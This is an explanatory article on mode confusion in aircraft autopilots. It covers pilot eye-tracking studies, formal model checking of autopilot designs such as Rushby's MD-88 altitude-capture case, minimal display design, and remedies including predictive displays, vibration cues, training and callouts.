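Eye tracking in simulators showed that experienced pilots failed to look at a third or more of all mode changes. If ordinary crews regularly do the same, an investigator can't explain a crash just by showing that the crew missed a mode change. The investigator also has to explain why the miss mattered on that flight and why nothing else alerted the crew.

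Sidney Dekker, who later studied the Turkish Airlines crash, and Erik Hollnagel had made a broader objection ten years after the NTSB's report. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), they argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around him) are folk psychology presented as science. They had three complaints:

- The terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things that researchers can measure.
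- No evidence could prove them wrong.
- People apply them to situations far from those in which they were developed.

Examples of the first fault are easy to find. AeroSafety World (2010) reported on a survey of US airline pilots that used the term "distraction complacency" for failing to notice the mode after a distracting event. The distraction may well explain the failure, but the word "complacency" adds nothing. Sarter and Woods sometimes did the same thing when they called a lack of mode awareness the "underlying reason" for their pilots' problems, since many of those problems consisted of not knowing what the modes were doing or would do next.

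Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure all three with questions, behavior and physiological recordings, separately from how well a person performs. For example, an experimenter can stop a simulation, ask the pilot which mode is active and compare the answer with the actual mode. A pilot may know the mode and still act badly, or be wrong about it without consequence. The three researchers also argued that the terms help to identify different problems, which call for different solutions.

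Their reply is convincing for experiments, where researchers take these measurements, but much less so for accident reports, where usually nobody can. In those reports, "the crew lost mode awareness" is just a summary of what happened. Dekker's own study of the Turkish Airlines crash does better by proposing that the crew held a specific false belief about which altimeter the autothrottle used. Researchers can check whether other 737 pilots share that belief.

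To count as a cause, a factor has to be something that researchers can measure before the mistake happens or separately from it. It also has to predict who will make the mistake, or when. The three causes make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is real | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the mental model | Pilots who wrongly describe a mode beforehand go on to mishandle it, even when they look at the label | Pilots who describe it correctly do no better |
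| A display that needs interpretation | Pilots with the same knowledge do better when the display shows what the aircraft will do | They do equally well with either display |
| Attention guided by expectation | Pilots look less often for changes they have no reason to expect | How often they look has nothing to do with what they expect |

Sarter and Woods's question about the aborted take-off provides a rough test of the first prediction. Six pilots understood what the autothrottle would do, counting three who realized it only when prompted. Three of those six had included disconnecting the autothrottle in their first answer, compared with one of the 14 who did not understand it. Knowledge seems to matter, although it clearly isn't enough. The numbers are small, and the researchers judged the pilots' understanding from the same conversation, so the two measurements are not fully independent.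 A better test would be to question pilots days before the flight and then have them actually abandon a take-off.

The 747-400 study gives some support to the prediction about expectation. Pilots failed to look at 40% of the less expected changes and 31% of the expected ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and the researchers decided which changes the pilots were likely to expect. The callouts that Björklund's pilots made without looking are stronger evidence that expectation often takes the place of checking.

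A recent experiment on a related question is an example of a fair test, because its results could contradict the researchers' prediction. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots each fly eight short flights in a simulated light aircraft, with events such as a lightning strike or a shift of heavy cargo. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on two separate questionnaires. During the events, they also sorted spoken numbers into odd and even, which gave an independent measure of how quickly they were thinking. The researchers predicted that both startle and surprise would slow the pilots down, but only startle was associated with slower responses. Because the pilots gave their ratings afterwards, those who had struggled may have remembered being more startled.

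Poor display design is a plausible explanation, but the least tested of the three. All the 747-400 pilots saw the same labels, so the study can't show whether the nine who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing would have acted if the display had shown that the aircraft was about to miss its descent.

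## Can a design be checked for mode confusion before anyone uses it?

Simulator experiments need a working system and trained operators, and they can cover only a few of the situations that might arise. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began looking for mode confusion in the design itself. They described what the machine does and what its operator probably thinks it does, then had a computer search for every sequence of events after which the two descriptions differ.

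Both descriptions take the form of a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states, a set of events, and rules that give the next state for each combination. A car's central locking has two states, locked and unlocked, and each press of the key switches between them. The mode logic of an autopilot fits this form well. So does a mental model, which usually has fewer states because people simplify. The search then works like this:

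1. Start the machine and the mental model in matching states.
2. Apply the same event to both and record the new pair of states.
3. Check whether the two agree on what the operator needs to know.
4. Repeat from every new pair, with every possible event, until no new pairs appear.

If a pair disagrees, the program prints the events that led to that pair. Computer scientists call this method model checking. The check always finishes because a machine with *m* states and a mental model with *n* states can form at most *m* × *n* pairs.

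John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, applied model checking to cockpits. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), he recommends it as a supplement to trials with pilots. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than any state machine does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby writes that in the design of computer hardware and communication protocols, searching all of a simplified model generally finds more faults than testing part of the real system.

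### The MD-88 that climbed through 5,000 feet

Rushby's example is the simulated MD-88 flight that failed to level off. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew received clearance to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute.

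As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a pitch mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began levelling off for 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

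The capture had in fact armed. But as the MD-88 nears the selected altitude, the autopilot disarms the capture and enters a pitch mode called ALT CAP, which levels the plane off. If the pilot then selects another pitch mode, ALT CAP ends and the autopilot will not stop the climb. The annunciator showed ALT CAP for a tenth of a second. After that, the only sign of trouble was a blank space where the armed label "ALT" had been. Pilots call an overshoot like this a "bust", and this one became known as "kill the capture".

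Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. He left out actual speeds and altitudes. The mental model has one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude.

| Event | What the machine does | What changes in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the ALT button | Arms the capture, or disarms it if armed | The pilot starts or stops expecting a level-off |
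| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Changes to that pitch mode | Nothing |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If the capture is armed, enters ALT CAP and disarms it | Nothing |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Enters altitude hold if in ALT CAP or if the capture is armed, and disarms the capture | The level-off is complete |

The machine will level off if the capture is armed or if the pitch mode is ALT CAP. The two descriptions therefore agree as long as this condition holds:

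*pilot expects a level-off* ⇔ (*capture armed* or *pitch mode = ALT CAP*)

Rushby's program broke the condition in three events:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the machine level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses ALT | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
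| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is the captain's sequence without the brief change to airspeed mode. The search took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

Leaving ALT CAP out of the mental model is not a fault in itself, because a pilot may know about it and reasonably regard it as just the way the autopilot carries out a capture. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) diagram the problem in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*. The pilot's model has one "capture active" state where the machine has two, one before ALT CAP and one during it. Selecting vertical speed before ALT CAP keeps the capture active, but selecting it during ALT CAP cancels the capture.

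### Repairing one surprise and creating another

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Everett Palmer of NASA had already analyzed this autopilot by hand and suggested a repair: keep the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made that change in his model and ran the search again. It took two more changes before the search found nothing:

| Design | Events found by the search | Disagreement |
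|---|---|---|
| The capture stays armed through ALT CAP, and altitude hold disarms it | Pilot arms the capture, then selects altitude hold | The machine has cancelled the level-off, but the pilot still expects it |
| As above, but selecting altitude hold only suspends the capture | Pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses ALT again to cancel | The pilot expects no level-off, but the aircraft is flying one in ALT CAP |
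| As above, and the ALT button does nothing during ALT CAP | None | None |

The first repair would have fixed the original case but caused the same problem in another. A pilot who armed the capture for 5,000 feet, paused the climb at 3,000 and then resumed it would again have climbed without limit. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might disturb other intended behavior, but they had not found this case in their analysis by hand.

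The last repair is less convincing than "no error found" suggests, because Rushby wrote the button press as a single rule for both the machine and the mental model. When the button stops working, the pilot in the model also stops expecting it to work. A real pilot who pressed it to cancel the level-off would probably expect something to happen. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and said that the best solution wasn't obvious. He also did not know whether his rules accurately described a real MD-88.

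He then tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly reverses the pilot's expectation, which produced many disagreements. Next, he added a cockpit light that shows when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With both additions, the pilot was never wrong about the capture after pressing something. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that pilots check the light every time, which the eye-tracking studies make hard to believe.

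### Six features that invite confusion

Leveson and Palmer had found the original problem by looking for features known to cause trouble. Leveson and colleagues published a list of these in 1997, and Bredereke and Lankenau give its six categories:

| Feature | How it invites confusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same entry or display can mean different things | The A320 window in which "-33" was a speed and "-3.3" an angle |
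| Inconsistent behavior | The machine responds differently in situations that seem alike | The A300-600 autopilot, which disconnected after a firm push in most modes but not in go-around |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a command | The MD-88 entering ALT CAP |
| Operator authority limit | The machine restricts what the operator can do, and the operator is wrong about when | The A330's stall protection, which is lost in alternate law |
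| Unintended side effect | An action does something extra that the operator did not anticipate | Pulling back the 777's thrust levers, which put the autothrottle into HOLD |
| Lack of feedback | The operator cannot see the current mode or a coming change | Degani's cruise control, which had no indicator |

In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues attribute such errors to designers who focus on turning inputs into the right outputs and on problems inside the computer. But a designer can't simply ban everything on the list, because an autopilot that never changed mode by itself, for example, would need a pilot to start every level-off by hand.

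Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, looked for these features automatically in a detailed specification of the system that chooses an aircraft's pitch and roll modes. They used a model checker and a theorem prover (a program that helps a person prove a statement from the system's rules). They often started with a claim that was probably false and studied how it failed.

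One such claim concerned roll mode, a default that the pilot never selects directly. People who knew the specification listed 19 ways for the system to enter it. Joshi and colleagues first checked that each one worked, and found exceptions, such as when a pilot presses two switches at the same time. They then tried to prove there were no others, and found two more. None of the 21 was surprising in hindsight, but nobody had produced the full list without the software.

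They also examined what each switch does apart from its main job. Pressing the flight director switch can turn off the mode labels, but only if all of these are true:

- The pilot's own flight director was on.
- The autopilot is off.
- The aircraft is not flying too fast.
- The other pilot's flight director is off.

The last condition appears only on the other pilot's display, so a pilot who doesn't look across the cockpit can't predict what the switch will do. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, one that affects how the system responds but that the display doesn't show. They thought this one was probably not a significant source of confusion, though the second flight director mattered a great deal on Asiana 214, which had a different design.

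Joshi and colleagues proved that any two different combinations of modes in their system produce different indications, so a crew using it would not face Degani's problem of two modes that look identical. But pilots also have to know what a label implies, which was the trouble with "VNAV ALT" in the 747-400 study, and a proof of this kind can't establish that they do.

### When does a mismatch count?

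Rushby's test requires the machine and the mental model to match exactly on the chosen point. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary. Someone who dials a phone number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, so neither is a surprise. The phone only needs to do what the caller is counting on and never do what the caller has ruled out.

They express this with a concept from computer science called failures refinement. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a system can produce. A *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. If *S* is the machine and *M* is the mental model, then *S* refines *M* when:

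traces(*S*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*S*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

The operator must allow for everything the machine can do and everything it can refuse to do. When this condition fails, there is an automation surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau call the failure a mode confusion if it remains after they leave out everything that doesn't affect safety.

They apply the test to the machine as the operator perceives it, so a chime that nobody can hear doesn't count as information. From this they derive four possible causes of mode confusion. The operator can have wrong knowledge of the machine, can simplify correct knowledge badly when concentrating on safety, can miss an event, or can slip when applying a correct model.

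Under this approach, a mode is a "potential future behaviour", so two internal states are the same mode if the machine would allow and refuse the same things from then on. This definition counts every surprise that affects safety as a mode confusion, including one caused by a broken sensor. That is fine for a computer search, but too broad for an investigator who wants to separate mode problems from other causes.

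Under the one-way test, an operator who has no idea what the machine will do, and knows it, never counts as confused, because they allow for every possibility. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that keeping track of many possibilities can overload a person, but they treat this as a separate problem. A designer therefore also has to specify what the operator must be able to predict.

Slides by Bredereke on *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describe a test of the approach on a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The researchers derived the mental model from an interview with a user and the machine's behavior from its program code. The two descriptions came to 1,200 lines. The analysis found several problems. One obvious risk was that the wheelchair would change course to pass an obstacle and then continue in the wrong direction, because the user hadn't noticed the change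 of mode and kept the joystick where it was. An added feature makes the chair return to its original heading.

### An autopilot that no pilot could predict

Sometimes the problem is not the pilot's mental model, because the display gives too little information for any model to work. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, found such a case in the autopilot of a widely used airliner that he does not name. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet in vertical speed mode and the autopilot begins its capture at 25,000. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot selects a new altitude:

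| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there |
| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot stores the altitude at which the capture began. It will fly to any new target above that altitude, even if the aircraft has to descend to get there. If the new target is below the stored altitude, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing. The stored altitude, 25,000 feet here, does not appear on any display.

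A pilot who has seen the first three cases will probably conclude that the aircraft always goes to the selected altitude, which is wrong in the fourth. The training manual suggested instead that the aircraft goes back to vertical speed mode and levels off only if the new altitude is still ahead of it, which is wrong in the third. Rushby showed that no compromise between the two rules could work, because the outcome depends on a number the pilot can't see. A pilot could note the altimeter reading whenever a capture begins, but Rushby thought this unrealistic for someone busy flying.

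A real crew ran into this problem in 1989. They had just left 26,500 feet on a climb to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

The crew suggested programming the autopilot never to climb above the last assigned altitude in this situation. Rushby thought that would prevent the overshoot but still leave pilots without a simple, accurate rule. He preferred either a light that shows whether the aircraft will level off, or a change to the logic so that selecting a new altitude during a capture always makes the aircraft fly to that altitude.

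### How little can a display show?

The light would be enough because the pilot needs to know only the consequence of the stored altitude, not the altitude itself. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* turns this idea into a general method for finding the smallest display and manual that still let the operator do the job. Showing every internal state would always suffice in principle, but the operator would then have to track them all.

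The method starts from the operator's task. Designers sort the machine's internal states into groups that the operator has to tell apart. The operator must always know which group the machine is in now and which group it will enter next. Two states can share a label if they meet two conditions:

- They belong to the same group.
- Any sequence of events that is possible from both leads to the same group from both.

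A simple washing machine might have only one button. The user needs to know whether the door is locked and whether it will be locked after they press the button.

| Internal state | Door | State after pressing the button | Door then | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Unlocked | Filling | Locked | Open |
| Finished | Unlocked | Filling | Locked | Open |
| Filling | Locked | Draining | Locked | Locked, water inside |
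| Washing | Locked | Draining | Locked | Locked, water inside |
| Draining | Locked | Draining | Locked | Locked, water inside |
| Spinning | Locked | Finished | Unlocked | Locked, press to open |

Six states form 15 pairs. Eight of these combine a locked state with an unlocked one, so they fail immediately. Spinning also fails when paired with filling, washing or draining, because the same button opens the door in one state but not the other. The remaining four pairs pass, so the six states need three labels.

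If a display had only two labels, "locked" and "unlocked", a user who saw "locked" could not tell whether pressing the button would open the door, even though the display looked adequate and its labels were always true. Degani's cruise control had the same fault.

The method also shows which events the display can leave out. The washing machine doesn't need to report that it has finished filling or washing, because the label stays the same. It does need to report that the drum is empty, since that changes what the button does.

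In larger machines, two states can be incompatible because of something that happens several steps later. The designer therefore goes through the pairs repeatedly, rejecting any pair that leads to a rejected one, until there are no more to reject. The designer then forms the largest possible groups of compatible states and picks a set of groups that covers every state.

### Why the obvious display was wrong

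Heymann and Degani's example is a car transmission with eight internal states: three in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes gear with a lever, and the transmission shifts automatically between the states within each gear. The obvious display has three labels, one for each gear. It fails because pushing the lever up selects medium from the first or second low state (L1 or L2) but high from the third (L3).

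They also tried splitting "low" into two labels, with the display moving to the second label after an automatic upshift. This failed after two events. When the transmission shifted from L1 to L2 and the driver then pushed the lever up, the driver's model indicated high gear while the car was in medium.

The method produces five labels, one for each of the three low states, one for medium and one for high. L1 and L2 need separate labels even though the lever does the same thing from both, because the next automatic upshift takes L1 to L2 but L2 to L3, and the display receives the same signal either way. If the transmission sent a different signal when it entered L3, L1 and L2 could share a label and four labels would be enough. The minimum number of labels therefore depends partly on which signals the machine can send.

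To check a proposed display, Degani and Heymann run the machine alongside the user's model, which here means what the display and manual together tell the user. They look for three kinds of fault:

- An **error state** is one in which the user's model indicates the wrong group, as when it indicated high gear and the car was in medium.
- A **blocking state**, also called a restricting state, is one in which the machine can make a displayed change that the user's model doesn't include. An unexplained label appears, and the manual gives no account of how the machine got there.
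- An **augmenting state** is one in which the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. The go-around switch on Emirates 521, which did nothing after touchdown, is an example.

The smallest display is not necessarily the clearest, and Heymann and Degani concede that their method can produce labels that are hard to relate to the machine. In a second example, they reduced nine states to five labels, and the same internal state could appear under either of two labels depending on how the machine had reached it. Several displays may also tie for smallest, and designers then have to choose among them on other grounds. The method determines what information the operator needs, but not how to present it or whether the operator will notice it.

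### Where does the mental model come from?

The results of a search depend on the mental model it uses, and a pilot's mental model can't be observed directly. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting a model from an individual "notoriously difficult and expensive", partly because people keep learning and forgetting. Rushby and colleagues think one person's model would be too specific to be useful anyway. They recommend a generic model, taken from training material or from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle".

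A model from a training manual has a weakness: it describes what pilots ought to believe, and the pilot flying Asiana 214 believed something else. Rushby suggested simplifying the manual's model in the ways that Javaux thought people do, by dropping conditions that almost never matter, and then testing the result. Designers could also test a pilot's model of one aircraft against another aircraft to find what a conversion course should emphasize, including mismatches like the one between the Asiana pilot's old Airbus and the 777.

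Twenty years later, the human was still the hard part to model. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and its surroundings from knowledge of the field. A model of the human, however, has to account for psychological and social factors that are difficult to express mathematically.

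### Size, motion and time

Every yes-or-no variable a designer adds can double the number of states. Twenty variables give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Rushby's examples were small enough to avoid it, with between 7 and 14 states for the MD-88, though he noted that the tools routinely handled tens of millions of states. A theorem prover doesn't have this limit, but the person using it needs much more skill.

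Numbers such as speed and altitude make the problem worse because they can take so many values. For the autopilot with the stored altitude, Rushby reduced altitude to 11 levels and let the aircraft move one level at a time. That was enough to find the surprise, but it would not show whether a crew has time to recover from one, which depends on how quickly the speed falls and the engines respond. Heymann and Degani left systems that combine modes with continuous motion, and systems with timing, to future research.

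The lack of a clock matters even for the MD-88. In Rushby's model, the pilot looks at the light and acts in a single step, so the information is never out of date. In the simulator, the autopilot changed mode a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. No one can read a light and stop a hand movement in that time. A display can therefore pass the search and still warn a pilot who is acting quickly too late, and the search can't show whether the pilot will be too busy to look.

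Designers also still have to decide which surprises are worth fixing. The loss of speed control on Asiana 214 required only a few modes and switches, so a search of the 777's logic for cases in which the autothrottle is on but no automatic system controls the speed would probably have found it. But Boeing already knew how HOLD behaved and had described it in a manual. It's unclear whether a printed list of events would have persuaded the company that the behavior was a problem.

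### From research to industry

The best-known analyses are mostly demonstrations by researchers on simplified designs. Even the one involving Rockwell Collins used a representative specification, not a product. Joshi and colleagues called finding mode confusion "as much an art as a science". These publications don't report how often manufacturers run such searches on the systems they sell.

Researchers have also applied the method to cars. In a conference poster, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) checked the specification of a system that a driver uses. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not settle what the system should do, and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed. The 23 unsettled transitions are a problem even before a driver is involved, because two manufacturers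 could follow the same specification and build cars that behave differently.

Leveson has since moved towards a broader form of hazard analysis. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, which she co-wrote with Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), adapts it to systems that people and automation control together. Unlike a state machine of an autopilot, this analysis can cover organizations and safety culture as well as software, but it doesn't search every possible sequence.

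Recent work tries to relax two of the method's assumptions. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes each part of a pilot-and-machine team by a formal contract, so that designers can verify a large system piece by piece and avoid some of the state explosion. The verification also covers cases in which equipment fails or the pilot acts unexpectedly.

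*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) notes that formal methods still mostly assume a fixed operator or one who behaves as prescribed. It proposes having the computer learn a simplified model of the operator and basing the automation's strategy on that model. It then tests the strategy on a more detailed simulation of human thinking rather than on real operators.

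## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Searching the design can show where pilots are likely to go wrong, but preventing those errors still requires changing the aircraft, its displays or the way pilots use them. In simulators, better signals help pilots notice mode changes. There is much less evidence that any of these remedies has reduced incidents on real flights, and manufacturers have adopted few of the new designs.

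### Fewer and simpler modes

The most direct remedy is to remove modes, or at least simplify the rules for switching between them. Researchers found 289 rules for switching between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them, according to Aviation Today.

Sarter and Woods recommended fewer modes in 1993 but expected commercial resistance. Airlines want different features, and the most precise or economical way to fly varies with the circumstances. One explanation designers gave Woods and Sarter was "We only provided what the customer asked for!" The aircraft carries all the modes, although each airline uses only some of them and airlines disagree about which ones are basic.

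Airlines can simplify matters themselves by forbidding certain modes, and *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that some do. This costs almost nothing, but a mode that pilots aren't allowed to select can still engage indirectly, as open descent probably did at Bangalore.

Boeing researchers designed a new system with only seven modes for the whole flight, including approach, landing and taxiing. Each control has one function. Pilots can choose an "early" or "emergency" descent, for example, and the display describes the flight path in words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". It also shows whether each target comes from the programmed flight plan or from the pilot.

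A Honeywell team led by Victor Riley tried to do without modes. With its system, pilots built commands in the language of air traffic control, for example by pressing "CROSS", typing the name of a waypoint and choosing "ABOVE" an altitude. Riley reported in Aviation Today that ten pilots planned and changed a route with this system in about half the time they needed with a modern graphical planning tool. The test measured how quickly pilots could enter instructions, so it doesn't show whether they would keep better track of what the automation did next.

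By 2021, a handful of redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little. Mumaw attributes this to economics. Airlines want their pilots to fly several versions of an aircraft under one type rating (the qualification to fly that type), and a new interface could require more training and make certification riskier. The manufacturer and the airlines would pay these costs early and could never identify which accidents the new design had prevented.

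### Displays that show what the aircraft will do

Designers who keep the modes can still explain them better. Woods and Sarter thought minor changes to the existing labels would achieve little. In a 1995 experiment that Rosenkrans cites, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

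In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a green border that appeared around the airspeed, altitude or heading when an active mode was controlling it. Twenty participants, with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched a simulated Boeing 777 approach to London Gatwick in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the borders, their individual looks at the display were shorter and they rated the task as less mentally demanding.

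Li and colleagues concluded that the borders improve pilots' awareness of the situation, which is more than these measurements can show. A shorter look may mean that a display is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the pilot has understood it. The participants were also only watching, not flying.

With the borders, a 777 pilot could still find out whether anything is controlling the speed without making the three checks otherwise needed. On Asiana 214, the "FLCH SPD" label stayed on when the pilot disconnected the autopilot. The borders would have helped only if the one around the airspeed had disappeared at that point and the crew had noticed.

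Woods and Sarter wanted displays that show what will happen next. Their model was the moving map, which shows pilots the route ahead so they can quickly spot a wrong turn. A vertical equivalent is harder to design, because the aircraft's future height depends on its speed and when each mode takes over, as well as its position. The automation's behavior also depends on future events, such as a new instruction from a controller.

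Mumaw proposed an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next, so the pilot doesn't have to work out from mode names how the aircraft will move. Adding a screen is probably cheaper than replacing the main display, but it gives pilots one more place to look. Mumaw had done only initial evaluations when he published the design.

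The US aviation industry had already asked for research of this kind. According to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *SE208*, a plan drawn up by a joint government and industry group, 15 of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents involved crews who lacked awareness of the state of the aircraft's systems. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (2019) gave NASA the lead in developing better displays between 2014 and 2019. Airline crews tried several designs in NASA's simulators:

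- In *Evaluation of Technology Concepts for Energy, Automation, and System State Awareness*, 13 crews tried an airspeed indicator that shows when the automation has stopped controlling the speed.
- In *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, ten crews tried a picture of the aircraft's predicted path over the next five minutes. It takes account of changes in speed, which existing path displays do not.
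- Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, compared a display called "Automation Does What?" with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787.

The airspeed indicator would have been directly relevant to Asiana 214, but that study's findings come largely from questionnaires and pilots' ratings, along with an analysis of two flights that nearly stalled. Etherington and colleagues also relied partly on pilots' comments. Such opinions help improve a prototype, but a pilot who has misunderstood a display may still rate it highly.

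More information can also make a display worse. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (2021), Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues reviewed existing designs. They found that the designs were often simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to expand without overloading the user. They thought predictive displays were promising because they might reduce the need for separate mode indicators.

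### Signals for the skin and the corner of the eye

Even a good display only helps a pilot who looks at it. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, therefore tried to reach pilots through touch. They recruited 21 flight instructors for a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and divided them into three groups. One group learned of uncommanded mode changes from the normal visual labels. The second felt a vibration from a small device on the wrist, and the third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the detection rates:

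| Signal | Mode changes that pilots noticed |
|---|---|
| Visual labels only | 83% |
| Vibration only | Nearly all |
| Vibration and visual labels | Nearly all |

Pilots with the vibrating device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most other events about one second faster. The vibrations helped most when the pilots were busiest, and did not make them worse at their other tasks.

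Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested two signals designed for peripheral vision, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Both improved detection and response times without harming other tasks, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reports a later experiment that may explain some of these misses. Pilots noticed such signals much less often against a moving background of similar colors, which is typical of modern cockpit displays.

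The 83% detection rate for ordinary labels is surprisingly high, since pilots in the eye-tracking studies failed to look at a third or more of mode changes. Sklar and Sarter had made detecting the changes part of the pilots' task, so these pilots were probably more watchful than usual. In normal flying, where pilots watch the labels less, a vibration might make a bigger difference. But pilots might learn to ignore it if it nearly always signaled a change they expected. An hour in a simulator can't show whether either would happen. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each group had only about seven pilots.

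A vibration also carries little information. Sklar and Sarter signaled one kind of mode change on the inside of the wrist and another on the outside. Pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases, but telling apart the 20 or more modes of an airliner by vibration would be much harder. A vibration would mainly prompt the pilot to look at the display, which would not have helped the nine pilots in the 747-400 study who had already looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

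Pilots also sometimes missed the signal when they were using the arm with the device on it, and an aircraft's vibrations could mask it.

### Training, callouts and flying by hand

Airlines can improve training without buying new aircraft, but they are reluctant to pay for the extra time. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the courses allowed. When airlines found better teaching methods, competition encouraged them to shorten the course rather than produce more proficient pilots.

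Teaching pilots more facts about the modes may only give them inert knowledge, which they can recall but not apply when they need it. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended practice in realistic situations and regular refresher training. An individual pilot will rarely meet the difficult cases, so the airline has to keep paying to teach skills its pilots seldom use.

The industry's main report on the subject, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), compared the automation policies of 16 airlines with 50 incidents. The most common policy told crews to use the level of automation that best suited the operation. This is little help to pilots who don't understand what the automation is doing or don't know how to correct it, as was the case in nearly all the incidents. Crews who switched to another level often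 made things worse.

The team recommended a simpler rule, "fly the airplane", which works even if the pilots never identify the mode. If the aircraft is not following the intended path or speed, they should immediately switch to a more direct level of automation, turning everything off if necessary, and work out what went wrong afterwards.

An experiment by Sarter and Woods, which Riley describes, gives it some support. Eighteen pilots had to abandon a landing in an Airbus A320 simulator from below 100 feet. At that height the autothrottle disconnects, and the usual lever position commands full thrust. Only one pilot avoided exceeding the speed limit for the flaps, and he did it by turning off all the automation.

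However, turning off only part of the automation can be dangerous. The team describes crews who moved the controls as they would in manual flight while the autothrottle was still on and in the wrong mode. The pilot flying Asiana 214 did much the same. The rule also doesn't help a crew that hasn't noticed a problem.

The team could not show that its recommendations reduce incidents. It studied 50 events in which the crew failed to correct the flight path in time, and did not compare them with flights on which crews followed the same policies and recovered quickly.

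Manual flying practice doesn't prevent mode confusion, but it makes turning the automation off a safer choice. An FAA advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages airlines to train pilots in manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation. The basic advice has changed little. Pilot Alex Fiorini told a safety meeting in October that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026).

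Callouts are the cheapest procedural remedy. Some airlines teach "verbalize, verify, monitor", in which both pilots announce a change, check it on the display and watch its effect. The US airlines' trade association also wanted pilots to scan the annunciator regularly, not only after pressing a button, because many modes change without pilot action.

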